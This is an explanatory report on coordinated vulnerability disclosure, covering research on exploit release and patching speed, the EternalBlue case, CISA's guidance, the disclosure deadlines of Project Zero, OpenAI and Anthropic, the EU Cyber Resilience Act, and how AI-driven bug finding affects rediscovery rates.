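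Kenna and Cyentia tested this possibility in a second report, using data on 13 million machines at nearly 500 organisations. Cyentia Institute's *Cyentia Cybersecurity Research Library* lists the report under May 2021. According to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, the researchers found little evidence that releasing exploit code led to earlier detection or made organisations fix vulnerabilities faster. The average shift was now 98 days, according to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*.

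This makes the detection theory less likely, and it gives finders a good reason to hold back working code until a patch exists. The evidence is not conclusive, although Kenna's chief technology officer, Ed Bellis, said that the research "should remove any doubt". The estimate doubled from one report to the next, which suggests that it depends heavily on the data and the method. Early attacks may also lead to early publication of exploit code, because the code sometimes becomes public when somebody catches attackers using it.

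Help Net Security reports that attackers exploited vulnerabilities with public exploit code 15 times as often as others, but about two-thirds of the exploitation seen inside companies involved vulnerabilities with no known public code. Many of those attacks are simple enough not to need it. The Cyentia author stresses that his results concern the release of exploits, not the disclosure of vulnerabilities, and he thinks disclosure is working much better than it used to.

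### How soon attacks begin

Several of these studies give a figure for attackers' speed, and people often quote such figures as if they measured the same thing. The second row below comes from earlier work by Frei, which Bilge and Dumitras describe.

| Period of the data | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Average time from publication to the first attack on a honeypot | 40 days without a patch, 16 days with one |
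| 2000–2007 | Share of exploits in public archives that were written within 30 days of publication | 94 per cent |
| 2008–2011 | Share of exploited vulnerabilities with a known attack within 30 days of publication | 42 per cent |
| 2019–2020 | Time for attackers to reach half of their peak activity | About 2.5 months |

The 94 and 42 per cent figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that attackers slowed down. Frei looked at when people wrote exploits, many of which only demonstrate that a vulnerability is real, while Bilge and Dumitras looked at when criminals used them. The 42 per cent also leaves out zero-days, which attackers had exploited before publication, and vulnerabilities that nobody ever exploited. In the 2019 data, attacks may have begun within days even though they took months to reach half of their peak.

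None of these figures describes the situation in 2026, because the newest is about six years old and AI models can now search code for vulnerabilities, as they have done with curl. An attacker could use the same ability to work out what a patch repairs. This would shorten the time between a patch and the first attack, though the older data cannot show by how much. An operator who waits a month to install a patch because attackers once took that long is taking a serious risk.

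### Whether publication speeds up patches

The full-disclosure movement argued that suppliers would hurry to fix a flaw if their customers knew about it. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Telang and Wattal, who found that software companies lose market value when somebody discloses a vulnerability in their products.

The most direct evidence that disclosure speeds up patching comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010). The paper combines records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

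Suppose, for example, that a supplier has a 1 per cent chance of finishing its patch each day. Half of such suppliers would finish within 69 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to nearly 2.5 per cent, half would finish within about 28 days.

The researchers also found that suppliers respond faster to severe vulnerabilities, that open-source suppliers patch faster than others, and that suppliers respond more slowly when CERT/CC is not the one disclosing. Repeating the analysis on a second public data set gave consistent results. This is reasonably good evidence for the full-disclosure camp, but, as usual, nobody chose at random which vulnerabilities to disclose. A coordinator may publish when it knows a patch is nearly ready, in which case the patch would follow quickly even if publication had no effect. But if finders mostly publish when a supplier is slow, the true effect could be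 larger than the estimate.

A vendor that rushes a patch has less time to test it, so the patch may be worse. Bilge and Dumitras cite a study in which more than 10 per cent of security patches had bugs themselves.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that finders should publish immediately. In the invented example, publication shortens customers' wait by about 40 days, but attackers know of the vulnerability for the four weeks that remain. If the finder keeps quiet, customers wait ten weeks, and attackers may discover the vulnerability themselves. Which is worse depends on how likely that discovery is. A finder who threatens to publish on a fixed date may get much of the benefit without alerting attackers, because a supplier that believes the threat has a reason to hurry while the vulnerability is still secret.

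Patches are now more often available when a flaw is disclosed. Frei found that 43 per cent of the vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2007 that suppliers eventually patched had a patch on the day of disclosure. In Cyentia's data for 2019, over 80 per cent of exploited vulnerabilities did. The two groups are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits the Cyentia author's view that finders and suppliers now coordinate better. If a patch is usually ready, the larger remaining problem is getting operators to install it.

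### EternalBlue

EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing, shows how much damage can follow even when the patch comes first. By most accounts, the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and used it for spying for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited on 14 March 2017. Newspapers later reported that the NSA had warned the company after learning that somebody had stolen the exploit. On 14 April, 31 days after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It encrypted the files on each infected machine and demanded payment. Within days it had reached around 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June and used the same exploit, although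 the patch had been available for 105 days.

While the NSA kept the vulnerability secret, it was probably used like most of the zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found, by a skilled attacker against few victims. The leak gave everyone else a working exploit. Operators had a month to install the patch before the leak, but many did not. If they patched at the pace that Cyentia measured for 2019, about half of the vulnerable machines were still unpatched on the day of the leak. Most of WannaCry's victims ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March.

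The harm also reached operators who had patched without delay. WannaCry and NotPetya could spread between machines without anyone opening a file, so a single unpatched computer could let them into a company's network. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, including some that had the patch. The share of unpatched systems therefore understates how many people were at risk.

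The case shows that the NSA could not guarantee its own secrecy. By keeping the vulnerability secret, it exposed every Windows user to the risk of a theft, and those users had no say. The agency's silence is less clearly to blame for all of this. If it had reported the vulnerability when it found it, Microsoft could have released the patch years earlier, and far fewer machines would have lacked it in 2017. But some operators leave old vulnerabilities open for years, and an earlier patch would have given criminals an earlier chance to study the weakness.

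Silfversten and colleagues contrast EternalBlue with Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors that researchers disclosed through a coordinated process. Manufacturers' costs from Meltdown and Spectre came mainly from repairs rather than attacks. The comparison supports coordination, but the flaws themselves were very different. EternalBlue let attackers take over a machine remotely, while Meltdown and Spectre mainly let a program already running on a machine read data it should not see. Meltdown and Spectre would therefore probably have caused less damage however they were disclosed.

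## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises suppliers on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CISA published it jointly with the NSA, the Japanese coordinator JPCERT/CC, and the national cybersecurity centres of the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Suppliers have no legal duty to follow the advice.

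### Reaching the supplier

The procedure starts before anyone has found a vulnerability, when the supplier publishes a policy that sets out which systems researchers may test, how to report a problem and what will happen after a report. CISA recommends covering as many systems as possible, since attackers will ignore any limits. The policy should still forbid harmful methods, such as overloading a server, and let researchers exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to confirm that it exists.

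The supplier also needs a private address for reports. A finder who cannot locate one may ask for help in public, where attackers can read it. Many websites therefore carry a security.txt file that gives the address in a standard format. CISA suggests acknowledging each report within a set time, such as two to three business days. It also advises suppliers to keep reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or accidentally reveal them.

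CISA had recently missed a report about its own systems. A contractor had put internal CISA passwords and keys in a public code repository, and GitGuardian, a security firm that scans such repositories, found them on 14 May 2026. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine notification emails went unanswered. The firm's researcher, Guillaume Valadon, also tried CISA's disclosure platform, but it handles vulnerabilities affecting the wider community. A journalist eventually alerted the agency. The journalist's site, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), reports that the data had been public for almost six months and included administrator credentials for three government cloud servers.

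GitGuardian had the repository taken down 26 hours after finding it, so the confusion delayed the takedown by a day at most. CISA later admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". Someone who finds leaked passwords needs a working contact, just as someone who finds a software vulnerability does. CISA requires federal agencies to publish a security contact for every government web domain they run, but the episode suggests that such a rule does not guarantee that a report reaches the right person.

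Finders may also keep quiet for fear of legal action, because testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test a system in good faith within stated rules. In CISA's sample wording, the supplier treats such research as authorised, promises not to take legal action over it, and agrees to confirm the authorisation if somebody else sues the researcher. The supplier cannot stop such a lawsuit.

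### From the report to the fix

A good report explains the vulnerability and includes a proof of concept, which is code or a set of steps that triggers it. Sending the report privately informs only the people who can fix the vulnerability. Poor reports waste their time. OpenAI, which uses AI to find vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, has a security engineer review each report before sending it, according to its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

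The supplier then tries to reproduce the fault to check whether the report is right and which versions are affected. When CISA acts as coordinator, it also checks each new report for duplicates, as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains. If two researchers have found the same vulnerability independently, an attacker may have found it too.

Next, the supplier rates each vulnerability's severity so its programmers can repair the most dangerous ones first. CISA warns suppliers not to assume that customers have followed earlier security advice, because that assumption would make many vulnerabilities look milder than they are.

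Severity is less useful for deciding how long to keep a vulnerability secret. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that severity affects the harm to users but not the chance that attackers will find the vulnerability. The formula for public notices supports her claim, because severity changes the size of the possible loss but not whether publication helps or hurts. But her claim may be too strong, since attackers probably search hardest where they expect serious vulnerabilities.

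CISA recommends that the supplier show its fix to the finder, who can check that it works. The supplier should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, has several times seen a first patch that was incomplete or created a new vulnerability. An incomplete patch is dangerous because attackers can study it while users believe they are safe.

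The finder and the supplier may also disagree about whether a vulnerability has been fixed. A supplier can switch off the faulty part of a program and leave the code unrepaired, or make a change on its own servers that the finder cannot inspect. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often exchanged several messages about a single report before reaching agreement.

### CVE numbers and public notices

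Many firms may describe the same vulnerability in different words. Its CVE number lets an operator see that curl's notice, Red Hat's record and a scanner's warning all refer to it. The number contains no details of the vulnerability, so suppliers can use it in private messages before publication.

Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities number vulnerabilities and publish a record for each one, giving the type of programming mistake and a severity score. CISA encourages suppliers to become authorities because they are best placed to describe faults in their own products, and it asks them to number vulnerabilities that their own staff find as well. One drawback is that a supplier that wants to avoid publicity helps decide whether its own mistake gets a number. OpenAI generally assigns numbers for software that it distributes but not for problems on its own servers. Users have nothing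 to install when a server is fixed, but outsiders lose a public record of what went wrong.

In a public notice, called an advisory, the supplier names the affected versions, explains the danger and tells operators what to install or change. The supplier should also say whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability. CISA recommends publishing the advisory where anyone can read it without logging in, and in a format that software can process. An operator with thousands of machines can then search for affected programs automatically. Because attackers can read the advisory too, suppliers normally publish it together with the fix.

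Some suppliers issue silent fixes, which repair a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes. Attackers can still discover the vulnerability by studying the patch, while operators see an ordinary update and may put off installing it. CISA therefore advises against silent fixes. Similarly, Project Zero publishes technical details after a fix because few defenders have the resources to study patches as closely as attackers do.

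### Why suppliers get a deadline

While a vulnerability is secret, the supplier can delay the fix with little consequence for itself. Its customers remain exposed and cannot protect themselves because they do not know about it. Google's researchers saw such delays for more than a decade before Project Zero, when they let suppliers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came.

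Project Zero therefore gave suppliers 90 days to release a patch. From 2021 to November 2026 it followed its 90+30 rule. If a supplier released a patch in time, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. If there was no patch, the team published on day 90. A supplier that needed up to 14 more days could ask for a grace period. The first two rows below are Project Zero's own examples.

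| When the patch came out | When the details became public |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, with a grace period | Day 120 |
| No patch by day 90 and no grace period | Day 90 |

A supplier that missed the 90-day deadline also lost the 30 days in which its customers could have updated before the details were published. If attackers were already exploiting the vulnerability, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

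Suppliers usually met the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 vulnerabilities between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025. Suppliers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 in the grace period, leaving 60 that became public without a patch. Of the 298 still unpatched after 90 days, suppliers fixed four-fifths in the next two weeks, which suggests that they were working towards the deadline.

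It is less clear that vendors became faster at patching. Project Zero's lifetime totals imply that about 17 per cent of its reports before February 2015 became public without a patch. After that date, 15 per cent were still unpatched at day 90. Most of the improvement in the published success rate, now about 97 per cent, therefore seems to come from the extra fortnight allowed after day 90.

Project Zero also says that one supplier's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It names neither supplier, and the improvements may have had other causes. Arora and colleagues' finding that disclosure speeds up patches is better evidence, although they measured the effect of publication, not of a threat to publish.

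The threat to publish works only if suppliers believe it. By July 2025, Google had extended the deadline in just ten of about 2,100 cases. Details of the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown stayed secret for 216 days, and those of four phone modem flaws for 136 to 174 days. Four other exceptions were vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, which Google kept secret for 23 to 101 days even though they came under its seven-day rule.

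In November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days and announced shorter deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes a similar change.

### OpenAI's open-ended timelines

OpenAI took a different approach when it began reporting vulnerabilities in other organisations' software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) made the company's disclosure timelines "open-ended by default", because OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, and thought that lasting fixes might take longer and need closer cooperation.

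Under the September 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI usually publishes only with the supplier's consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the supplier is unreachable or has not acted diligently, or if the law requires it. It may also do so to protect its own interests or the public's.

Having no fixed deadline helps a supplier with a difficult repair, because OpenAI does not have to publish the details while customers are still exposed. It would also help a small project that received fifty reports in one week and could not fix them all by the same day. But a supplier that does not know when OpenAI will publish has less reason to hurry. If the supplier is merely slow, users are worse off than under a fixed deadline, since they may go indefinitely without learning of the danger.

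OpenAI's reason for allowing more time can also support shorter deadlines. If its models find more vulnerabilities, other people's models probably will too, and some of those people will be attackers. Project Zero and Anthropic both cited the greater risk of rediscovery as a reason for shortening their deadlines. OpenAI did say it expected its policy to change substantially as AI automated more of this work.

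### When many suppliers share a flaw

If two suppliers use the same faulty component, and one patches its product in May and the other in August, attackers can study the first patch and attack the second supplier's customers until August. A coordinator tries to prevent this by arranging a common publication date. CISA takes reports for coordination through the online platform VINCE, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

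A common disclosure date is hard to keep when many suppliers are involved. Suppose twelve suppliers must patch the same vulnerability, and each has a 95 per cent chance of finishing within 90 days. If the chances are independent, all twelve will finish on time in only about 54 per cent of cases. When any supplier is late, the coordinator must either publish while some customers have no patch or make the punctual suppliers' customers wait.

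CISA also warns that an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a certain date, is more likely to fail when it has many participants. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, and the choice of whom to include followed no consistent rule.

### Bug bounties and non-disclosure agreements

CISA suggests that suppliers consider bug bounties or public recognition for finders, but does not treat payment as essential to coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Finders often have little say in how much they are paid. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI offers up to $7,500 for serious, reproducible flaws in products that act on a user's behalf, but decides the amount itself.

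The terms of a bounty can matter more than the amount. If the finder must sign a non-disclosure agreement that never expires, the supplier can pay the bounty and leave the vulnerability unfixed, because the finder can no longer threaten to publish. Customers then never hear of the problem. CISA advises suppliers against such blanket agreements. It also advises suppliers that use an outside firm for their bounty programme to check that its rules do not prohibit CVD. Finders do promise to stay silent until an agreed date as part of CVD, but those promises do not cause the same problem.

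### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) turns much of this advice into law for manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. As adopted, it requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns of such an attack on its product must send three reports:

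- an early warning within 24 hours;
- general information about the vulnerability, the exploit and possible precautions within 72 hours;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available.

The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security team and ENISA at the same time. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

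The Act does not require manufacturers to report every unexploited vulnerability to the authorities, though anyone may report one voluntarily. Partial rivalry gives a good reason for this limit, since a leak does the most damage when no attacker yet knows about the vulnerability. The national team may delay passing a report to other countries for good security reasons, such as an ongoing CVD process.

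From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a CVD policy and a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools. They must provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The updates are free for ordinary customers. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in somebody else's component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written, which could help projects such as curl.

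Manufacturers must publish information about a vulnerability once an update is available, so they cannot fix it silently and never disclose it. In justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. The Act requires manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities "without delay" but sets no number of days, so the deadlines finders set will still matter.

### Complaints from suppliers and researchers

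Suppliers object that a disclosure deadline can endanger the customers it is meant to protect, because attackers may learn of a vulnerability that has no patch. Project Zero replies that few vulnerabilities are still unpatched at the deadline, and that a patch for those usually follows soon afterwards. Its reports typically describe only one of several weaknesses that an attacker would have to combine, and it thinks anyone skilled enough to do the remaining work could probably manage without the report.

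That reply has become weaker. Silvanovich writes that AI models now let attackers turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, and a detailed report should be at least as useful to them as a patch. The stronger defence of deadlines is that attackers may find the vulnerability anyway while the supplier delays.

Suppliers also told Project Zero that a tight deadline makes them fix the bugs Project Zero reports before more serious ones, and that some companies might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline. Project Zero has answered the first complaint by encouraging all researchers to set deadlines, which it hopes will make suppliers invest enough to fix every important bug in time. This may work for a large company, but a small one with two programmers and twenty equal deadlines would still have to choose which bugs to fix first. Project Zero answered the second complaint by shortening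 its deadlines gradually.

Volunteers are even less able to hire help. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. Her figures show that volunteers can work quickly, but don't measure the strain on them. The curl maintainers also fix vulnerabilities quickly, but still had to stop taking reports for a month.

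Researchers complain that suppliers ignore them. A coordinator can help, and under its new policy Anthropic aims to contact one after 15 days without a reply. Other suppliers answer but deny that the fault is a security problem or refuse to repair it. Project Zero then publishes the details and its own assessment of the supplier's response. It argues that there is no reason to keep a harmless fault secret. The team says suppliers now assess its reports more carefully as a result. But if a supplier is wrong to call a fault harmless, the mistake puts its customers at risk, because attackers can read about a vulnerability that nobody plans to fix.

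## How long a flaw should stay secret

Finders have never agreed on one length for the disclosure window, the time between the private report and the planned publication. Google (2010) chose 60 days for critical vulnerabilities. It wanted to set the limit at the point where users would be better off knowing about the danger, so that they could, for instance, switch off the affected service, and did not mean to punish slow suppliers. Google moved to 90 days in 2015, and many others did the same, although CERT/CC's default is 45. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced a move to 30 days, though Anthropic's applies only to serious vulnerabilities.

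### A model of the best window

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents a mathematical model of how long a flaw should stay secret. A planner, such as CERT/CC, sets the window to minimise the total cost to society, and the supplier then decides when to release its patch. Left alone, the supplier typically takes longer than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the cost of the delay.

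An invented example follows the same logic. Suppose a supplier can finish a patch quickly only by taking programmers off other work. Each day of delay saves it $20,000 up to day 30 and $3,000 after that. While the vulnerability is secret, customers lose an average of $5,000 a day, because attackers may find it on their own. Once it is public and unpatched, they lose $50,000 a day. The supplier itself bears a tenth of those losses, for example through lost sales.

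After day 30, each day of delay saves the supplier 3,000 dollars and costs it only 500 while the vulnerability is secret. Publication raises that cost to 5,000 dollars, so the supplier releases its patch the same day. But if the planner publishes on day 20, the supplier still waits until day 30, because each day of delay before then saves it 20,000 dollars and costs it 5,000.

| Day of publication | Day of patch | Customers' losses (dollars) | Supplier's saving from waiting past day 30 (dollars) | Net cost (dollars) |
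|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |
| 90 | 90 | 450,000 | 180,000 | 270,000 |

Thirty days is the best of these windows. A shorter one exposes customers before the patch is ready, and a longer one lets the supplier delay the work while attackers keep looking. Arora and colleagues similarly find, in general terms, that the planner should shorten the window to push the supplier, and that in some cases the patch then arrives on the day of disclosure.

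Now suppose attackers get better at finding vulnerabilities, so customers lose 25,000 dollars a day even while this one is secret. Thirty days is still the best choice, but waiting for 90 days now costs an extra 1.32 million dollars instead of 120,000. Publishing on day 20 costs an extra 250,000 dollars instead of 450,000.

Arora and colleagues extended their model by letting the supplier choose the quality of its patch, and found that a longer window does not always produce a better patch. They also let some users protect themselves without a patch. These users give the planner a reason to shorten the window further, but they can raise the total cost because they impose a cost on users who cannot protect themselves.

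*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker. The vendor discloses a vulnerability by releasing an update, and each user decides whether installing it is worth the trouble. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker needs few resources to search for zero-days. If searching takes many resources, the hacker might never have found the vulnerability, but the update reveals it, and the hacker can use it against anyone who has not installed the update. AI models that search code reduce the resources needed, so on this argument they strengthen the case for disclosure.

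### Estimates of rediscovery before AI

Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2004 that rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw, was probably rare. He found little sign that fixing vulnerabilities was reducing the number left to find. This suggested that programs contained so many that two people would seldom find the same one. If so, a finder who publishes a vulnerability tells attackers something they would probably never have learned otherwise.

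Andy Ozment tested the idea in 2005 by counting how often Microsoft credited more than one finder in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) gives his result as just under 8 per cent.

Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied zero-days that exploit developers had kept to themselves. They estimated that outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of them in a year. The vulnerabilities stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, according to the security company Flashpoint. Herr and colleagues used records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found much higher rates. The first version of their study covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put rediscovery at 15 to 20 per cent within a year, according to Naked Security. The Hill's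 *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* presented this as a correction of RAND's estimate.

Herr and colleagues then checked their data by hand. Some of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing, and others were repeated reports from one person. The revised version, which covers about 2,600 vulnerabilities, gives an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. Herr's slides from the same year, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, give only 6.2 per cent for Chrome. The result evidently depends heavily on how one samples and counts.

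The studies also measured different things. Ozment and Herr's team counted cases where different people reported the same vulnerability to its supplier, while RAND counted secret vulnerabilities that became public. RAND's figure is a yearly rate, but Ozment's 8 per cent and the revised 12.7 per cent are shares of a whole collection of records. Duplicates are likely in browsers and phones because they attract many bounty hunters, whereas people who develop exploits for secret use may prefer vulnerabilities that others will overlook. None of the studies could count rediscoveries by attackers who told nobody, which matter most for the length of the window.

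A low rediscovery rate can have two explanations, according to the 2017 slides. Vulnerabilities may be hard to find, or there may be so many that people rarely find the same one. Keeping one secret for a while is fairly safe in either case, but in the second, fixing a single vulnerability gives only modest protection because attackers can look for another.

### From a yearly rate to a disclosure window

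If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, the chance that somebody finds a flaw again during the window is

P = 1 − exp(−λT)

where

- P is the chance of at least one rediscovery;
- λ is the rediscovery rate per year;
- T is the length of the window in years;
- exp is the exponential function.

A 5.7 per cent chance in one year corresponds to a λ of 0.0587. Ninety days is 0.247 of a year, so P is about 1.4 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other windows and rates. The bottom row assumes that half of all flaws are rediscovered within 90 days. Nobody has measured a rate that high, but the row shows what would follow if AI made rediscovery common.

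| Rediscovery rate | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 per cent a year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 20 per cent a year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50 per cent in 90 days (assumed) | 21% | 29% | 37% | 50% |

Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 prevents about one rediscovery for every hundred flaws at RAND's rate and 29 at the assumed rate.

That benefit must be weighed against the harm from flaws that become public without a patch. Suppose that suppliers patch on day 80 when they have 90 days and on day 28 when they have 30, but miss the shorter deadline for some flaws, and that a missed deadline does as much harm as a rediscovery. At RAND's rediscovery rate, the shorter window is worthwhile only if suppliers miss the deadline for fewer than one flaw in a hundred. At 20 per cent a year, they can miss it for about three in a hundred. At the assumed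 rate, customers are still better off even if suppliers miss it for a quarter of all flaws.

This comparison probably overstates the case for the shorter window, because publication informs every attacker at once, while a rediscovery may involve one person who reports the flaw and does no harm. But publication also lets users take precautions, which they cannot do after a secret rediscovery.

The assumption of a constant daily chance is also doubtful. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original report. For Android, somebody else therefore reported at least 13 per cent of vulnerabilities in the first month, while the formula gives 1.8 per cent for a yearly rate of 20 per cent. Several people may look at the same code at once, perhaps because it is new or because somebody has released a better tool. Heartbleed,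 a serious vulnerability in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

If rediscoveries cluster like this, a 30-day window removes less of the risk than the table suggests, because most of the risk falls within those 30 days. But part of the clustering may come from repairs. Once a supplier has fixed a vulnerability, nobody can find it again in the current version, so later months have fewer duplicates.

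### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November, and Anthropic followed three days later. Anthropic's change applies to vulnerabilities it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| Period | Project Zero | Anthropic, high or critical severity | Anthropic, other severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 13 November 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| From 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 30 days | 45 days |
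| From 2 February 2027 | 60 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| From 3 January 2028 | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Both give rediscovery as a main reason. Anthropic writes that the old rules assumed people fixed software at human speed and that two finders rarely found the same bug. It believes neither is still true, because models can help write patches and a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. Silvanovich writes that a vulnerability reported today puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported last year. Neither source gives a figure for the increase it describes.

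Project Zero's other reason is that it now has too many reports to settle each one with the supplier. It finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and under its 90+30 rule it had to agree with the supplier on whether each one was fixed and whether a grace period applied. Under the new rule, which it calls "Full X", it publishes the details X days after the report whether or not there is a patch, so it doesn't need the supplier's agreement.

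At first, this gives some suppliers more secrecy than before. If a supplier patched on day 10, the details were published on day 40 under the old rule and are published on day 90 under the new one. But if a supplier patches on day 83, its customers now have seven days to install the patch before publication, instead of 30. From 2028, even a patch released on day 10 will leave only 20 days. Unlike the old rule, the new one rewards early patches, because customers get an extra day to install the patch for each day sooner it is released.

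Google's Project Zero abandoned its fixed 30-day wait between patching a flaw and publishing the details. It thinks AI lets attackers work out a vulnerability from its patch almost at once, so the wait gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic is keeping a wait but shortening it from 45 days to 30. Google's bounty programme also keeps one. It will automatically publish reports that earned at least 10,000 dollars, but no sooner than 30 days after the fix. A wait still makes sense if some attackers cannot reconstruct an exploit from a patch, and Silvanovich herself calls instant exploitation an imperfect model of how attackers behave.

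Anthropic also gives suppliers 15 more days for less serious vulnerabilities, whereas Project Zero gives the same time for all of them, based on Silvanovich's argument that severity does not affect the chance of discovery. That argument considers each flaw separately, but a small supplier with many reports has to fix some later than others, and Anthropic's policy lets it leave the mild ones until last. This partly answers the complaint that tight deadlines draw suppliers away from more serious bugs. Project Zero has less need for extra days because it reports only vulnerabilities of substantial severity.

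Grading by severity has its own drawback. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity when the two disagree, so a maintainer who calls a serious vulnerability moderate gains 15 days. Anthropic may also allow 14 more days to a supplier that is making progress, and it will negotiate a date for flaws in a shared technical standard or in software that is hard to update, such as that used in power stations. Project Zero has abolished its grace period and expects to make exceptions only rarely, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

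Anthropic has had trouble keeping its existing 90-day deadline. Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, published by the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public register of findings in mid-2026. Ten undisclosed findings had passed the deadline, and 168 more were due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity findings were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate towards the maintainers, but a supplier that has seen a 90-day deadline pass without publication has less reason to believe that a 30-day deadline will be kept.

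### Evidence that AI has made rediscovery more common

Rediscovery should increase as finders discover more vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has 10,000 vulnerabilities and two finders each discover 100 of them at random. On average, they will have one in common. If each discovers 1,000, they will have an average of 100 in common, and the chance that a vulnerability found by one has also been found by the other rises from 1 to 10 per cent. Two finders who use the same AI model probably do not search at random, so their discoveries should overlap even more.

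Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's bounty programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The reports are also three times as long on average, because AI agents write them as well as find the bugs.

A fifteenfold rise in duplicates does not mean that a given vulnerability is 15 times as likely to be rediscovered. Google does not publish the number of duplicates or the total number of reports. If it received 1,000 reports in 2023, of which 100 were duplicates, and now receives 15,000, of which 1,500 are duplicates, the proportion is still 10%. In the random example, duplicates grow with the square of the finders' effort, so a fifteenfold rise needs only about four times as many finds from each person, and the chance of rediscovery also rises about fourfold. Some duplicates may not be independent discoveries, as when one person reports the same bug twice.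 Herr and colleagues had to remove such cases from their data.

Of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's register, 1,654 are marked as duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Anthropic's models therefore found some bugs more than once, which suggests that an attacker with a similar model would find some of them too, though it is not evidence that anyone has. Garrity found more direct signs of overlap with outsiders. For several findings, the patch seemed to be older than Anthropic's report, and AISLE, the firm that also found vulnerabilities in curl, had discovered and fixed one OpenSSL vulnerability well before Anthropic reported it.

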